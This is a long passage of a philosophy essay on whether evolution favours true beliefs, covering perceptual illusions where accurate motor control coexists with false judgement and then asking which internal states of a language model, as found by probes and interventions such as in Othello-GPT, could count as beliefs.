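In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog only laid eggs, it could do well by seeing very fresh and very salty pools as alike, since both are bad for eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, it needs to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

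Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose 11 pools range from the freshest to the saltiest, and a frog sees each as either red or green. One frog sees the middle five as green and the others as red, which suits egg-laying. Another sees the five freshest as red and the six saltiest as green. Each frog knows which colour is better on average for its current purpose and picks a pool of that colour at random. For eggs, the pools are worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, from freshest to saltiest. For larvae, their value falls steadily from 20 to 0, and for washing off parasites, it rises steadily from 0 to 20.

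| Purpose | Average benefit, colours suited to eggs | Average benefit, colours in order of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11 |
| Finding larvae | 10 | 16 |
| Washing off parasites | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 37.6 | 42 |

The first frog does much better at laying eggs, but its colours are useless for the other two purposes. The second frog is not especially good at laying eggs but does better overall.

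In their simulations, Berke and colleagues used the same scale of 11 resources and two colours. Each run began with 1,000 agents, each of which saw the resources in randomly assigned colours. In every generation, an agent made 100 choices, each from between two and 11 resources, and it always knew how much each resource was worth for the current task. It could change which colour it preferred from task to task, but not which resources looked red or green. Agents had offspring in proportion to their total benefit, and each resource's colour had a 0.1 per cent chance of switching in the offspring. They tested nine different numbers of tasks, with 1,000 runs of 1,500 generations for each. They counted an agent's perception as veridical, or true to the world, if each colour covered one unbroken stretch of the scale. About 99 per cent of the possible colourings do not meet this criterion.

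With one task, the most common colouring at the end was veridical in only 8 per cent of runs, much as Hoffman would predict. This rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. Berke and colleagues excluded tasks in which a resource's value rises or falls steadily, as with the larvae and parasites above, because these automatically favour veridical colours.

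Many of the randomly chosen tasks were similar, so an animal may need fewer than the hundreds of tasks these numbers imply. In a second set of simulations with only two tasks, veridical colours won in about 10 per cent of runs when the tasks were nearly identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half and 100 per cent when they overlapped by a tenth. Berke and colleagues suggest that interface theory may still be right about animals with few goals, perhaps dung beetles.

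Berke and colleagues' argument depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If an apple looked one way to a hungry person and quite different to someone who wanted to throw it, each appearance could be distorted to suit its purpose. They doubt that perception works like this, partly because illusions persist even when we know about them, but they admit that psychologists still disagree. They also assume that similar resources have similar values and that an animal has far more tasks than perceptual dimensions.

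The simulations support Ramsey's comparison with maps better than they support true belief. The agents have no beliefs, and their colours are indicators in Plantinga's sense. A veridical colouring only has to group neighbouring resources together, and it may distinguish only low from high. The tribe that believes in witches could easily have such a colouring for ripe and unripe fruit. To infer true beliefs from these results, we also need a reason to think that a state's content fits the way the animal uses it.

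Dalla Riva proves a similar result in *Between Interface and Truth*. If an animal must use one fixed set of internal states for all its tasks, and has enough of them, the best set distinguishes exactly those conditions that make a difference to at least one task. As its tasks become more varied, the animal never needs fewer distinctions and often needs more. But it loses nothing by merging conditions that make no difference to any task. With only one task, the proof gives Hoffman's result.

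Critics have also raised other objections to interface theory. Dalla Riva cites Barton Anderson's objection that an animal has to correct its internal state during its own lifetime. If it senses only that its salt level is bad, for instance, it cannot tell whether it needs water or salt. Angelucci and colleagues suggest in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that information that seemed useless can increase an animal's fitness when the environment changes.

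### Cheap false alarms

Some errors do help animals. Stich, who also distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, argued that natural selection can favour a cautious way of forming beliefs that usually produces false ones. Suppose that an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away does it 1 unit of harm and always works, while being caught does 100. If the probability of a predator is *p*, staying does 100*p* units of harm on average, so running is better whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, an animal that runs from 20 rustles flees needlessly 19 times on average, but it suffers only 20 units of harm, while one that ignores them suffers 100 on average.

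The animal's state on these occasions is false 95 per cent of the time if its content is "there is a predator here", but true every time if its content is "there is some risk of a predator here". The animal runs from the same rustles whichever content the state has, so we cannot tell from this one response how many of its beliefs are true.

A second use for the state can help to decide what it represents. Suppose the animal could also move to a new burrow, at a loss of 50, to avoid a predator that would otherwise catch it at the old one. Moving is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50 per cent. An animal that was sure of a predator at every rustle would move each time, losing 50 to avoid an average loss of 5. An animal that registered only a small risk could run and return to its burrow later. An animal that uses one state for both decisions therefore does better if the state represents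 the risk accurately. Lemos's birds face no such pressure, because their only response to noises is to fly away.

An error about distance can be useful in the same way. Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and benefits from the extra caution. But if the animal underestimates all distances and has not learned to correct for this, it may try to jump a stream that is too wide.

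Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for misbeliefs that evolution had favoured because they were useful. They did not count animals that merely act cautiously, since these need not believe anything false. The only candidates they accepted were "positive illusions", such as people's tendency to think too well of themselves and their prospects. Boudry and Vlerick agree that directly adaptive misbeliefs are hard to find.

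### Beliefs that escape correction

Positive illusions help for a different reason from false alarms. Someone who overrates her chances may try harder or worry less, and she benefits from holding the belief whether or not it is true. Flexible use still limits how far such beliefs can stray from the truth, because a woman who greatly overrates her swimming may drown. It limits beliefs about distant or unobservable things much less. Lemos quotes Plantinga's remark that some naturalists, including E. O. Wilson and Michael Ruse, consider belief in God false but adaptive. If the benefit came from sharing the belief with one's neighbours, for example, a false belief would serve as well as a true one. Evolving Thoughts' *what however is the eaan* separates beliefs about the environment from social beliefs, and the flexible-use argument is strongest for beliefs about the environment.

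The reply is also weak for beliefs that guide few actions. Graber and Golemon use scientists' preference for simple theories to revive a narrower form of Plantinga's argument. They point out that Copernicus valued the simplicity of his astronomy although Ptolemy's made the same predictions. In their view, natural selection cannot explain why simplicity should lead scientists to the truth. If simplicity does not lead to the truth, scientists who rely on it are like people who choose between theories with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Graber and Golemon offer the argument as an exploration and do not claim that it is sound. Still, their example involves a kind of belief that success in hunting or avoiding predators would do little to correct.

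Even a false belief about something near and dangerous can go uncorrected if another state controls what the person does. Plantinga's bather leaps away from the alligator because of his indicators, so he does not need a second mistake to offset his false belief about mangoes. That belief would endanger him if he acted on it, for instance by reaching out to pick fruit. In Marta's more ordinary case, one state of her brain keeps her off the rotten footbridge, and her belief that it is safe mainly affects what she says about it. She can keep believing this without falling in, though a friend who takes her advice may fall.

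## Human cases of accurate control and false judgement

Marta is imaginary, but psychologists have studied real people who control their movements accurately while saying something false about what they are handling or doing. Such a person has an accurate state and a contrary belief only if she believes what she says, which she may not if she is only reporting how something looks or feels. Her belief must also be about the same matter as the state that guides her movements, so that the two could not both be accurate.

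### Two cubes of equal weight

If you lift a small box and a large one that weigh the same, the small one feels heavier. For many years the leading explanation of this size-weight illusion was that people expect the small box to be light and lift it with too little force, so it rises more slowly than they expected and feels heavy.

Flanagan and Beltzner tested this explanation in 2000 by asking people to lift a large cube and a small one of equal weight in turn, using a handle with force sensors. As Flanagan, King and colleagues (2001) describe in *Sensorimotor Prediction and Memory in Object Manipulation*, the lifters at first used too much force on the large cube and too little on the small one. After lifting each cube five to ten times, they used the same, correct force on both. Yet every one of them still felt the small cube as heavier, and the illusion was as strong as before.

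The sensors can show what weight a lifter's motor system expects. The force in her fingers starts to build before the cube leaves the table, when she cannot yet feel its weight, and it builds faster if the expected weight is greater. In their own experiment, Flanagan, King and colleagues gave 24 people two cubes that each weighed 0.39 kg. The small cube was about nine times as dense as the large one. For the first five pairs of lifts, force built faster for the large cube, but over the next 15 pairs there was no reliable difference. Some lifters returned after 15 minutes and others after a day, and both groups still used suitable forces.

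*Lifting without Seeing* reports a similar result with three cubes. The lifters soon corrected the force they used, but the illusion did not weaken. All the cubes did come to feel heavier, presumably because the lifters were getting tired.

Other experiments suggest that the correction is less complete. Buckingham and Goodale (2010), in *The influence of competing perceptual and motor priors*, found that people soon corrected the rate at which they built up force, but went on using more lifting force on the large cube. Harris, Saccone and colleagues (2024), in *New evidence for the sensorimotor mismatch theory of weight perception*, found no correction. They asked 34 volunteers to lift two 300-gram cubes, with sides of 5 and 8 centimetres, 62 times in a mixed order. Goggles blocked the volunteers' view between lifts so that they could not learn from watching the experimenter handle the cubes.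 The volunteers used about 17 per cent more force on the large cube, and this difference did not shrink during the experiment.

Harris and colleagues want to revive the older explanation. They point out that researchers have used at least 11 measures of force, often without saying why they chose them, and that some measures show a correction where others don't. They also found that cubes felt lighter when people lifted them with more force. But that correlation combined the results for both cubes. The large cube received more force and also felt lighter, so force and perceived lightness would be correlated even if force had no effect on how heavy the cubes felt.

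Their other experiment avoids this problem by using two cubes that looked identical but weighed 127 and 518 grams. People used about 6 per cent more force on the light cube after lifting the heavy one than after lifting the light one, and it also felt lighter to them. This fits the older explanation, though contrast alone might make a light object feel lighter after a heavy one. When Harris and colleagues looked at each cube separately, they found only a weak relation between force and felt weight for the light cube, and none for the heavy one.

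It is therefore uncertain when people learn to use the right force. But several other laboratories have replicated Flanagan and Beltzner's result, and where people do learn, the illusion remains.

### Whether force and heaviness are the same matter

According to Flanagan Lab's *Distinct sensorimotor and perceptual weight memories*, "the brain learned the true weights of the objects". If so, the lifter's brain represents the cubes as equally heavy while the lifter judges that one is heavier, and the representation contradicts the judgement. But perhaps the brain has stored only a command to the muscles, such as "squeeze this hard and pull this hard". A command is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict a judgement about weight.

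An experiment on switching hands counts against this second description. Chang, Flanagan and Goodale (2008), in *The intermanual transfer of anticipatory force control in precision grip lifting*, found that when people had learned to lift the cubes with one hand, their grip forces with the other hand matched the cubes' actual weights, not the felt ones. A command to the muscles of the right hand would not work for the left, so the lifters had probably stored something about the cubes themselves. On a function-based theory of content, there is a good case that a state that sets the correct force for either hand represents weight.

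The feeling of heaviness may represent something other than weight. Zhu and Bingham argued in 2011 that it helps people choose objects to throw, because objects of different sizes that feel equally heavy are the ones they can throw farthest. If they are right, the feeling gives accurate information about throwing. A lifter who concludes from it that the small cube would weigh more on a scale is still mistaken, and that conclusion does contradict a motor state that represents the two weights as equal.

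### False appearances and false beliefs

Suppose the lifter now puts both cubes on a scale and sees that they weigh the same. The small one will still feel heavier, but she will no longer believe that it is. If she had to post the cubes, she would expect to pay the same for each. By Stich's tests of access and integration, she believes that they weigh the same, and the feeling has become a false appearance that she does not accept. False appearances do not lower her truth ratio, which counts only beliefs.

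Many experiments on illusions measure appearances. Harris and colleagues told volunteers to report the weight they felt, not the weight they expected or thought correct. A volunteer who suspected that the cubes weighed the same would still have followed these instructions by giving the small one a higher number if it felt heavier.

People's expectations before lifting also seem to have little influence on the illusion. *Size Matters* (Buckingham and Goodale, 2013) used large and small cubes of metal and polystyrene, all adjusted to the same weight. People expected the metal cubes to be denser, but the illusions did not follow their expectations about heaviness.

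Flanagan, Bittner and Johansson reported in 2008 that practice can reverse the size-weight illusion. After people had spent a long time lifting objects of which the smallest were the heaviest, the larger of two equally heavy cubes felt heavier to them. They had corrected their lifting forces much sooner. Their perception of weight may have changed more slowly because a lifetime of handling ordinary objects supports the usual association between size and weight.

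Someone who has never heard of the illusion will probably trust the feeling and believe that the small cube weighs more. If the state that sets her lifting force represents the weights correctly, she tracks them accurately while believing something false about them. But she holds that belief only because she lacks a piece of information, and seeing the cubes on a scale would correct it.

### Reaching for a disc among circles

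In the Ebbinghaus or Titchener illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than a disc of the same size surrounded by large ones. Aglioti, Desouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, tested whether the illusion also affects grasping. They showed 14 people pairs of thin discs like poker chips. In some pairs the discs were the same size but looked different, and in others they differed in size but looked the same.

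Participants followed a rule, such as picking up the left disc if the two looked equal and the right disc if they did not, so their choices showed how the discs looked to them. People open their finger and thumb in proportion to a disc's size as they reach for it, and Aglioti and colleagues measured this gap before the fingers made contact. The choices followed the illusion, but the gap depended mostly on the disc's true size.

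Many researchers took this as evidence for David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's view that the brain has one visual pathway for conscious perception and another for controlling action. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that the illusion affected the gap in the 1995 experiment about 65 per cent as much as it affected judgements, although these researchers often described grasping as immune to the illusion.

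The design may explain even the remaining difference. People compared two discs, one in each kind of surround, when they judged size, but they reached for only one. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, note that a direct comparison makes this illusion about 50 per cent stronger. If the illusion changed both the apparent size of a single disc and the grasp by 1 millimetre, a direct comparison would show an effect of 1.5 millimetres. The effect on the grasp would then be 67 per cent of the effect on judgement, close to the figure in the 1995 data, even though the illusion affected perception and grasping equally. Smeets and Brenner (2006), in *10 Years of Illusions*, had already concluded that the 1995 experiment did not firmly support two visual systems.

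Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) ran the largest test, with 144 people in four laboratories, and reported it in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*. They settled their design before collecting data, and showed each person only one disc and its surrounding circles at a time. The illusion affected grasping about as much as it affected perception. The results also ruled out a suggestion from defenders of the two-pathway view that people adjust their grip to avoid the surrounding circles, as if these were obstacles.

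Whitwell and Goodale accepted both results but replied that only a display with two discs could test their view. In *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, Kopiske and colleagues answer that Goodale's own group had once used single displays as evidence that grasping resists the illusion. They also criticise Haffenden and Goodale's 1998 two-disc experiment, which Whitwell and Goodale consider the best test. Participants showed how large a disc looked by holding finger and thumb apart, without reaching for it. This measure gave an illusion of about 4.7 millimetres, but when people compared the discs directly it was only 2.4, or 1.6 after allowing for the effect of comparison. Until someone explains why the two measures of perceived size differ so much, it is hard to use either to show that perception differs from grasping.

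Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, showed pairs of discs to 24 people and recorded their eye movements to test the suggestion that grasping resists the illusion only because people look at the disc they are reaching for and ignore the rest. Grasps again resisted the illusion, while judgements and finger-and-thumb estimates did not, and where people looked could not explain the difference. This supports Aglioti and colleagues, but the quantitative evidence that this illusion affects grasping and judgement differently is weaker than its fame suggests.

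Other illusions may provide better cases. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used a modified illusion involving diagonals that changed people's judgements of size by about 10 per cent but had no effect on their grasps. They think people grasp an object by sending each finger to a position on its edge, without using its size at all. In their view, the Ebbinghaus illusion affects grasping because, unlike most size illusions, it also changes where the edges seem to be.

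If so, the judgement is about the object's size, while the accurate state is about the positions of its edges. The two can still conflict, because an object whose edges are 40 millimetres apart cannot be 44 millimetres wide. But grasping the object doesn't require any part of the brain to work out the distance between the edges, so the conflict may go undetected. As with the cubes, someone who knows about the illusion can see the object as 44 millimetres wide without believing that it is.

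### A card and a slot

In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F. She could still see colours and textures, but could no longer recognise things by their shape or say which way a line sloped. In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) showed her a slot like a letter box's, which they could set at different angles. She did very badly when they asked her to hold up a card at the same angle as the slot. But when they asked her to post the card, she turned it to the right angle as she reached and put it through the slot almost as well as healthy people did.

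A state of D.F.'s brain therefore tracked the angle of the slot, and other parts of her brain used it to turn her wrist. But she had no contrary belief. She knew that she couldn't tell the angle, and if someone pressed her to guess and she guessed wrong, she would not believe her guess. Her brain tracked the angle without her having a belief about it, as other people's brains track binocular disparity. Her case is striking because other people do have beliefs about the angles of the slots they see.

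D.F. could sometimes access the information indirectly. Dijkerman and Milner reported in 1997 that she could copy the slope of a line fairly well, apparently by imagining herself drawing it. In doing so she might form a true belief about the slope. This makes Stich's test of access harder to apply to her, because a state can be available for verbal report in one task but not in another.

Researchers disagree about how good D.F.'s control was and what it depended on. Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012) compared her results with those of a new group of healthy people and concluded that her movements were not entirely normal. In the same year Thomas Schenk published an experiment in which D.F. looked at a cylinder in a mirror while reaching for another behind the mirror. When there was nothing there for her to touch, her grip no longer matched the size of the cylinder she saw. Schenk concluded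 that touch had helped her adjust her grip in earlier experiments.

Whitwell, Milner and others replied in 2014 with an experiment in which the cylinder behind the mirror was always the same size. D.F. could not learn the visible cylinder's size by touching the hidden one, but her grip still varied with that size. This is a good answer to the suggestion that she got the size from touch, though she may have needed to touch something for her grasping to work normally. The objection about touch applies to grasping and largely does not affect the evidence from her success at posting the card. Still, a single patient with extensive brain damage is weak evidence about how other people's beliefs relate to their movements.

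### What catchers say about their gaze

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied a skill that many healthy people have, catching a ball that is coming straight towards them. The catcher has to decide whether to run forwards or backwards. McLeod and Dienes had earlier found that catchers do this by controlling how the angle of their gaze changes as they watch the ball.

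Some simple physics shows why this works. Suppose the catcher is standing where the ball will land. The ball approaches at a horizontal speed *u* and takes a time *T* to arrive. If we ignore air resistance and measure from the height of her eyes, then after a time *t* the ball's height is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is *u*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of her angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance:

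tan α = *gt*/2*u*

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives. If the rise slows, the ball will land in front of her and she must run forwards. If it speeds up, she must run back. She doesn't need to work out where the ball will land.

The table gives her angle of gaze for a ball that spends three seconds in the air and approaches at 10 metres per second, with *g* rounded to 10.

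| Time | Standing where the ball lands | Standing 5 metres too far back | Standing 5 metres too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 27° | 22° | 34° |
| 2 seconds | 45° | 34° | 63° |
| 2.5 seconds | 51° | 32° | 90° |
| 3 seconds | 56° | 0° | the ball is behind her |

Most of the people Reed and colleagues questioned could not say what happens to the angle of their gaze. Many failed to recognise the right description even just after catching a ball. Some confidently chose wrong descriptions that would have made a catch impossible if followed. For example, a gaze that rises and then falls, as in the third column, is that of someone who stands still and watches the ball drop in front of her.

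This is a better case of tracking with a contrary belief than the cubes or the discs. The confident catchers were not describing an illusion they knew was one. They also seem to have been wrong about the angle of gaze that guided them. Their brains must have registered that angle to control it, and it cannot both rise throughout and fall at the end.

One could object that the catchers had no belief about their gaze until someone asked. Stich made a similar point about the men who might have noticed enlarged pupils only when questioned. A catcher may also have been thinking of the ball, which does rise and then fall, and wrongly assumed that her gaze did the same. Her belief would still be false, but it would be new and have few connections to her other beliefs, and nobody would be worse off for holding it.

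### A ball dropped on the move

A ball that someone drops while walking continues forward as it falls. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983), in *Intuitive Physics*, studied the common belief that it falls straight down. In tests of this kind, about half of the students gave the straight-down answer. If a person walking at 1.5 metres per second drops a ball from a height of 1.25 metres, it takes about half a second to reach the floor and lands about 75 centimetres ahead of where she let go.

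McCloskey and colleagues traced the belief to how the fall looks. The ball keeps pace with the walker, so it stays below her hand all the way to the floor. An onlooker who sees the ball's motion against the walker's body will see it drop vertically, which is how it moves relative to her. The onlooker goes wrong in concluding that it also falls vertically relative to the floor. The perception is of motion relative to the walker and the belief is about motion relative to the floor, so the perception can be accurate while the belief is false.

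The belief that a dropped ball falls straight down can also affect what people do. McCloskey described an experiment in which students had to drop a ball onto a target on the floor as they walked past. Many let go when their hand was directly above the target, so the ball landed beyond it. Their false belief guided their action and they missed, much as critics of Plantinga would expect, so they are not an example of accurate control combined with a false belief. An example would be someone who regularly hits such targets but still says that the ball falls straight down.

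### Explaining one's own choices

People can also be wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for a reason, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

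Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their choices. In their view, we explain ourselves with common theories about why people do things, and so our explanations are often no better than an observer's would be. (Researchers have asked the same of the explanations that language models give for their answers.)

The main criticism is that the experiment did not give shoppers a fair chance to be right. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effect of position appears only when many people's choices are compared, so no single shopper could observe it. Newell and Shanks (2014) added that position was probably not the immediate cause of anyone's choice. A shopper may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new one if it seemed at least as good as the last. She would then tend to choose the pair on the right, but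 she could still be correct in saying that she chose it because it seemed the best made.

If the criticism is right, many shoppers did not hold false beliefs about their immediate reasons, although they were still wrong to say position had made no difference. The shoppers also had no accurate state that guided them to the right choice, because the stockings were identical. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that accurate tracking can coexist with false belief, even if Nisbett and Wilson interpreted it correctly.

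An older experiment they also discuss comes closer. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. If someone was stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and made it sway. People often found the solution within a minute, but most said the idea had just come to them or gave some other explanation.

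Some state of these people's brains had registered the swaying cord and helped them solve the problem. If they later denied that the cord had helped, their statements were false. But the false belief was about where an idea had come from, so it did not contradict the brain state, which correctly represented the cord.

### How far the errors extend

The naive lifter and the confident catcher are the best examples of people with an accurate state and a contrary belief. Each is wrong about only one thing. The lifter knows that there are two cubes in front of her and that one is larger, and the catcher knows that someone threw a ball and that she caught it.

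Adding up the errors of different people would be a mistake. If half of a group of students believe that a dropped ball falls straight down, that is no evidence that half of any one student's beliefs are false. Even someone who made every mistake described here would have only a few more false beliefs, and these would lower her truth ratio even less than the forager's beliefs about spirits lowered hers.

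The errors also tend to be about things where a mistake does little harm. The catcher can be wrong about her gaze because she doesn't use that belief when she runs. The students who dropped a ball onto a target did act on their belief, and each miss gave them a reason to let go earlier next time. Someone who was wrong about most of what she handled every day could still handle it accurately only if almost none of her beliefs guided her movements.

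## Which states of a language model could be its beliefs

When a lifter says that the small cube is heavier, the lifter is clearly the one making the judgement, but when a language model produces a statement, it is less clear who or what is making one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play Captain Rook, a sailor who thinks the Earth is flat. In Rook's voice, the chatbot writes that careless ships fall off the edge. But when the user asks for the quickest way from Peru to the Philippines, it has Rook sail west across the Pacific and gives a distance that is right only for a globe. Some state of the system seems to track the shape of the Earth, and it is not obvious what, if anything, believes that the Earth is flat.

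A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes the result. The changing lists are the model's activations. From the last token's list in the final layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. What each layer does depends on the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first to predict the next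 token in a huge body of text and then to give answers that people rate highly.

### The network, the conversation and the character

Every answer depends on the weights, so the trained network is one candidate for what holds the beliefs. Training can change the network in ways that last from one role to the next. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to hold beliefs about themselves, for example that they were worthless. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the models chose the trained belief more often than chance from among equally positive or negative ones. Models trained to believe they were worthless also stated their own needs less often than models trained to believe the opposite. In four sets of results, this difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 for other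 pairs of opposite beliefs. But some effects, such as giving up on hard problems, appeared with any negative belief, so they may reflect general gloominess more than the content of a particular belief.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we do not talk to the network. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his three reasons: a model is an abstract function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may send successive messages in one conversation to computers in New York, Texas and California, each of which handles many other conversations at once.

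Chalmers favours the conversation as the candidate. He thinks we talk to a "thread", a series of stretches of processing, each starting from the text passed on by the one before. He says the thread has "quasi-beliefs", meaning roughly that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it really has any.

Beckmann and Butlin also think the conversation is a better candidate than the network, but only while the same model is running it. They describe an experiment in which the model Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before the second line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words so far but not that state, and it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin take this to suggest that a conversation with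 such a switch contains two minds, one after the other.

The remaining candidate is the persona, the character in whose voice the model answers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. A model trained on novels, interviews and screenplays can continue a text in many voices, and developers steer it towards that of a helpful assistant. But the model need not settle on one character. In a game of 20 questions, a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has usually not chosen one. If the player asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters likewise remain possible as long as they fit the conversation.

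Later work suggests that some characters are more definite than this. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had models play 275 roles and averaged their activations for each role. In one model, four directions, or patterns of change in the activations, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

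Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation in which a model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they shifted the stored activations from its earlier answers towards the assistant end of this direction, it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona can depend on a state that researchers can find and change.

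Captain Rook may be a role that the assistant plays rather than a stable persona. Beckmann and Butlin draw this distinction, and cite evidence that convincing historical roles leave a model's representations of truth largely intact. If Rook is a role, the line about the edge of the Earth is no more a sincere assertion than an actor's lines are. But they also cite a finding that what a network represents as true can change with the persona. To show that a model represents one thing and sincerely says another, an investigator therefore has to find a state and a statement that belong to the same candidate believer.

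### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that reads a property from the model's activations. To train one to recognise true sentences, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru".
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token.
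3. They adjust the probe until it gives high scores to the activations from true sentences and low scores to the others. The model itself stays the same.
4. They test the probe on new sentences, preferably about other subjects.
5. They compare its success with a baseline, such as a similar probe for a network with random weights.

Suppose a model had only two activations for each sentence, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a trained probe computed the score *s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. A sentence with activations 3 and 1 would score 5, and one with activations 1 and 4 would score −2. The probe converts the score into a probability of truth with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which gives 99 per cent for the first sentence and 12 per cent for the second. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but a linear probe works the same way.

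The probe receives only the model's activations. If it accurately classifies new sentences as true or false, the activations must carry information about whether those sentences are true, or about something that correlates with truth in the test, such as how familiar a claim is.

A probe can find information in an activation that the model does not use. A metal bolt in a bookcase lengthens slightly as the room warms, so someone with a precise enough instrument could read the temperature from it, but nothing else in the room depends on its length. The temperature could also be read from the metal strip in a thermostat, which switches on the heating. To show that an activation is a subpersonal representation, researchers also need evidence that other parts of the model use it.

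### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can test what a state represents by causal intervention. They change the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected if the state has its supposed content. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from grammar. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are". If a researcher changes the state that supposedly represents the plural into one for the singular, "is" should become more likely.

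The best-known case is a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

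Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of an Othello board as empty, black or white from the activations of a network trained to predict moves. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified only about 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter when the network had random weights. The researchers then changed the activations mid-game until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and the average number of errors, judged against that board, fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not just recalling sequences of moves from its training.

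Linear probes had done little better on the trained network than on the random one. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the probes had been trained to detect the wrong content. The network represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes trained with those labels worked very well, and the researchers could change the network's representation of the board by adding a simple pattern to the activations. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reported that the network computes the board state from many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than from one general rule of the game.

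Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network trained only to predict can form subpersonal representations of the unobserved facts its data depend on. It is poor evidence about belief, because the network can produce only moves and so makes no statements of belief to compare with its internal states. The legal moves also follow directly from the board position. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can't work out what a model would write from its beliefs in the same way, because its answers also depend on what else guides them.

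### Good prediction without the expected model of the world

Despite Othello-GPT's success, a network may predict accurately without an accurate picture of its subject. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions accurately. They then trained it a little more to output the forces acting on the planets. These forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one set of solar systems to another.

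Vafa and colleagues also further trained Othello networks to output the board. When these networks got the board wrong, their answer often allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. This fits Dalla Riva's result about animals with several tasks. A network that only has to output legal moves may treat two boards alike if they allow the same moves.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because a probe can recover the board even if a network relies on something simpler when it learns a new task. They also do not show that the planetary network believed a false law of gravity. It may have had no representation of force until the further training, just as a catcher can control her gaze without any belief about its angle.

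### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four further standards that a state representing truth should meet to be like a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Binocular disparity, Stich's clearest example of something that is not a belief, illustrates these standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the registration of disparity meet it? |
|---|---|---|
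| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where we would expect true beliefs | Yes |
| Coherence | It is consistent, and it covers "not", "and" and rewordings | No, because it does not combine with other claims |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects | No, because it covers only one |
| Use | The system relies on it as it would on a belief | In part, because it guides only depth perception |

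Coherence resembles Stich's inferential integration but is easier to satisfy. A model might assess "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" separately and represent both as true. Integration would require the first state to help produce the second. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) described a more direct test, in which researchers change one belief and check whether the beliefs that follow from it also change while unrelated ones stay the same.

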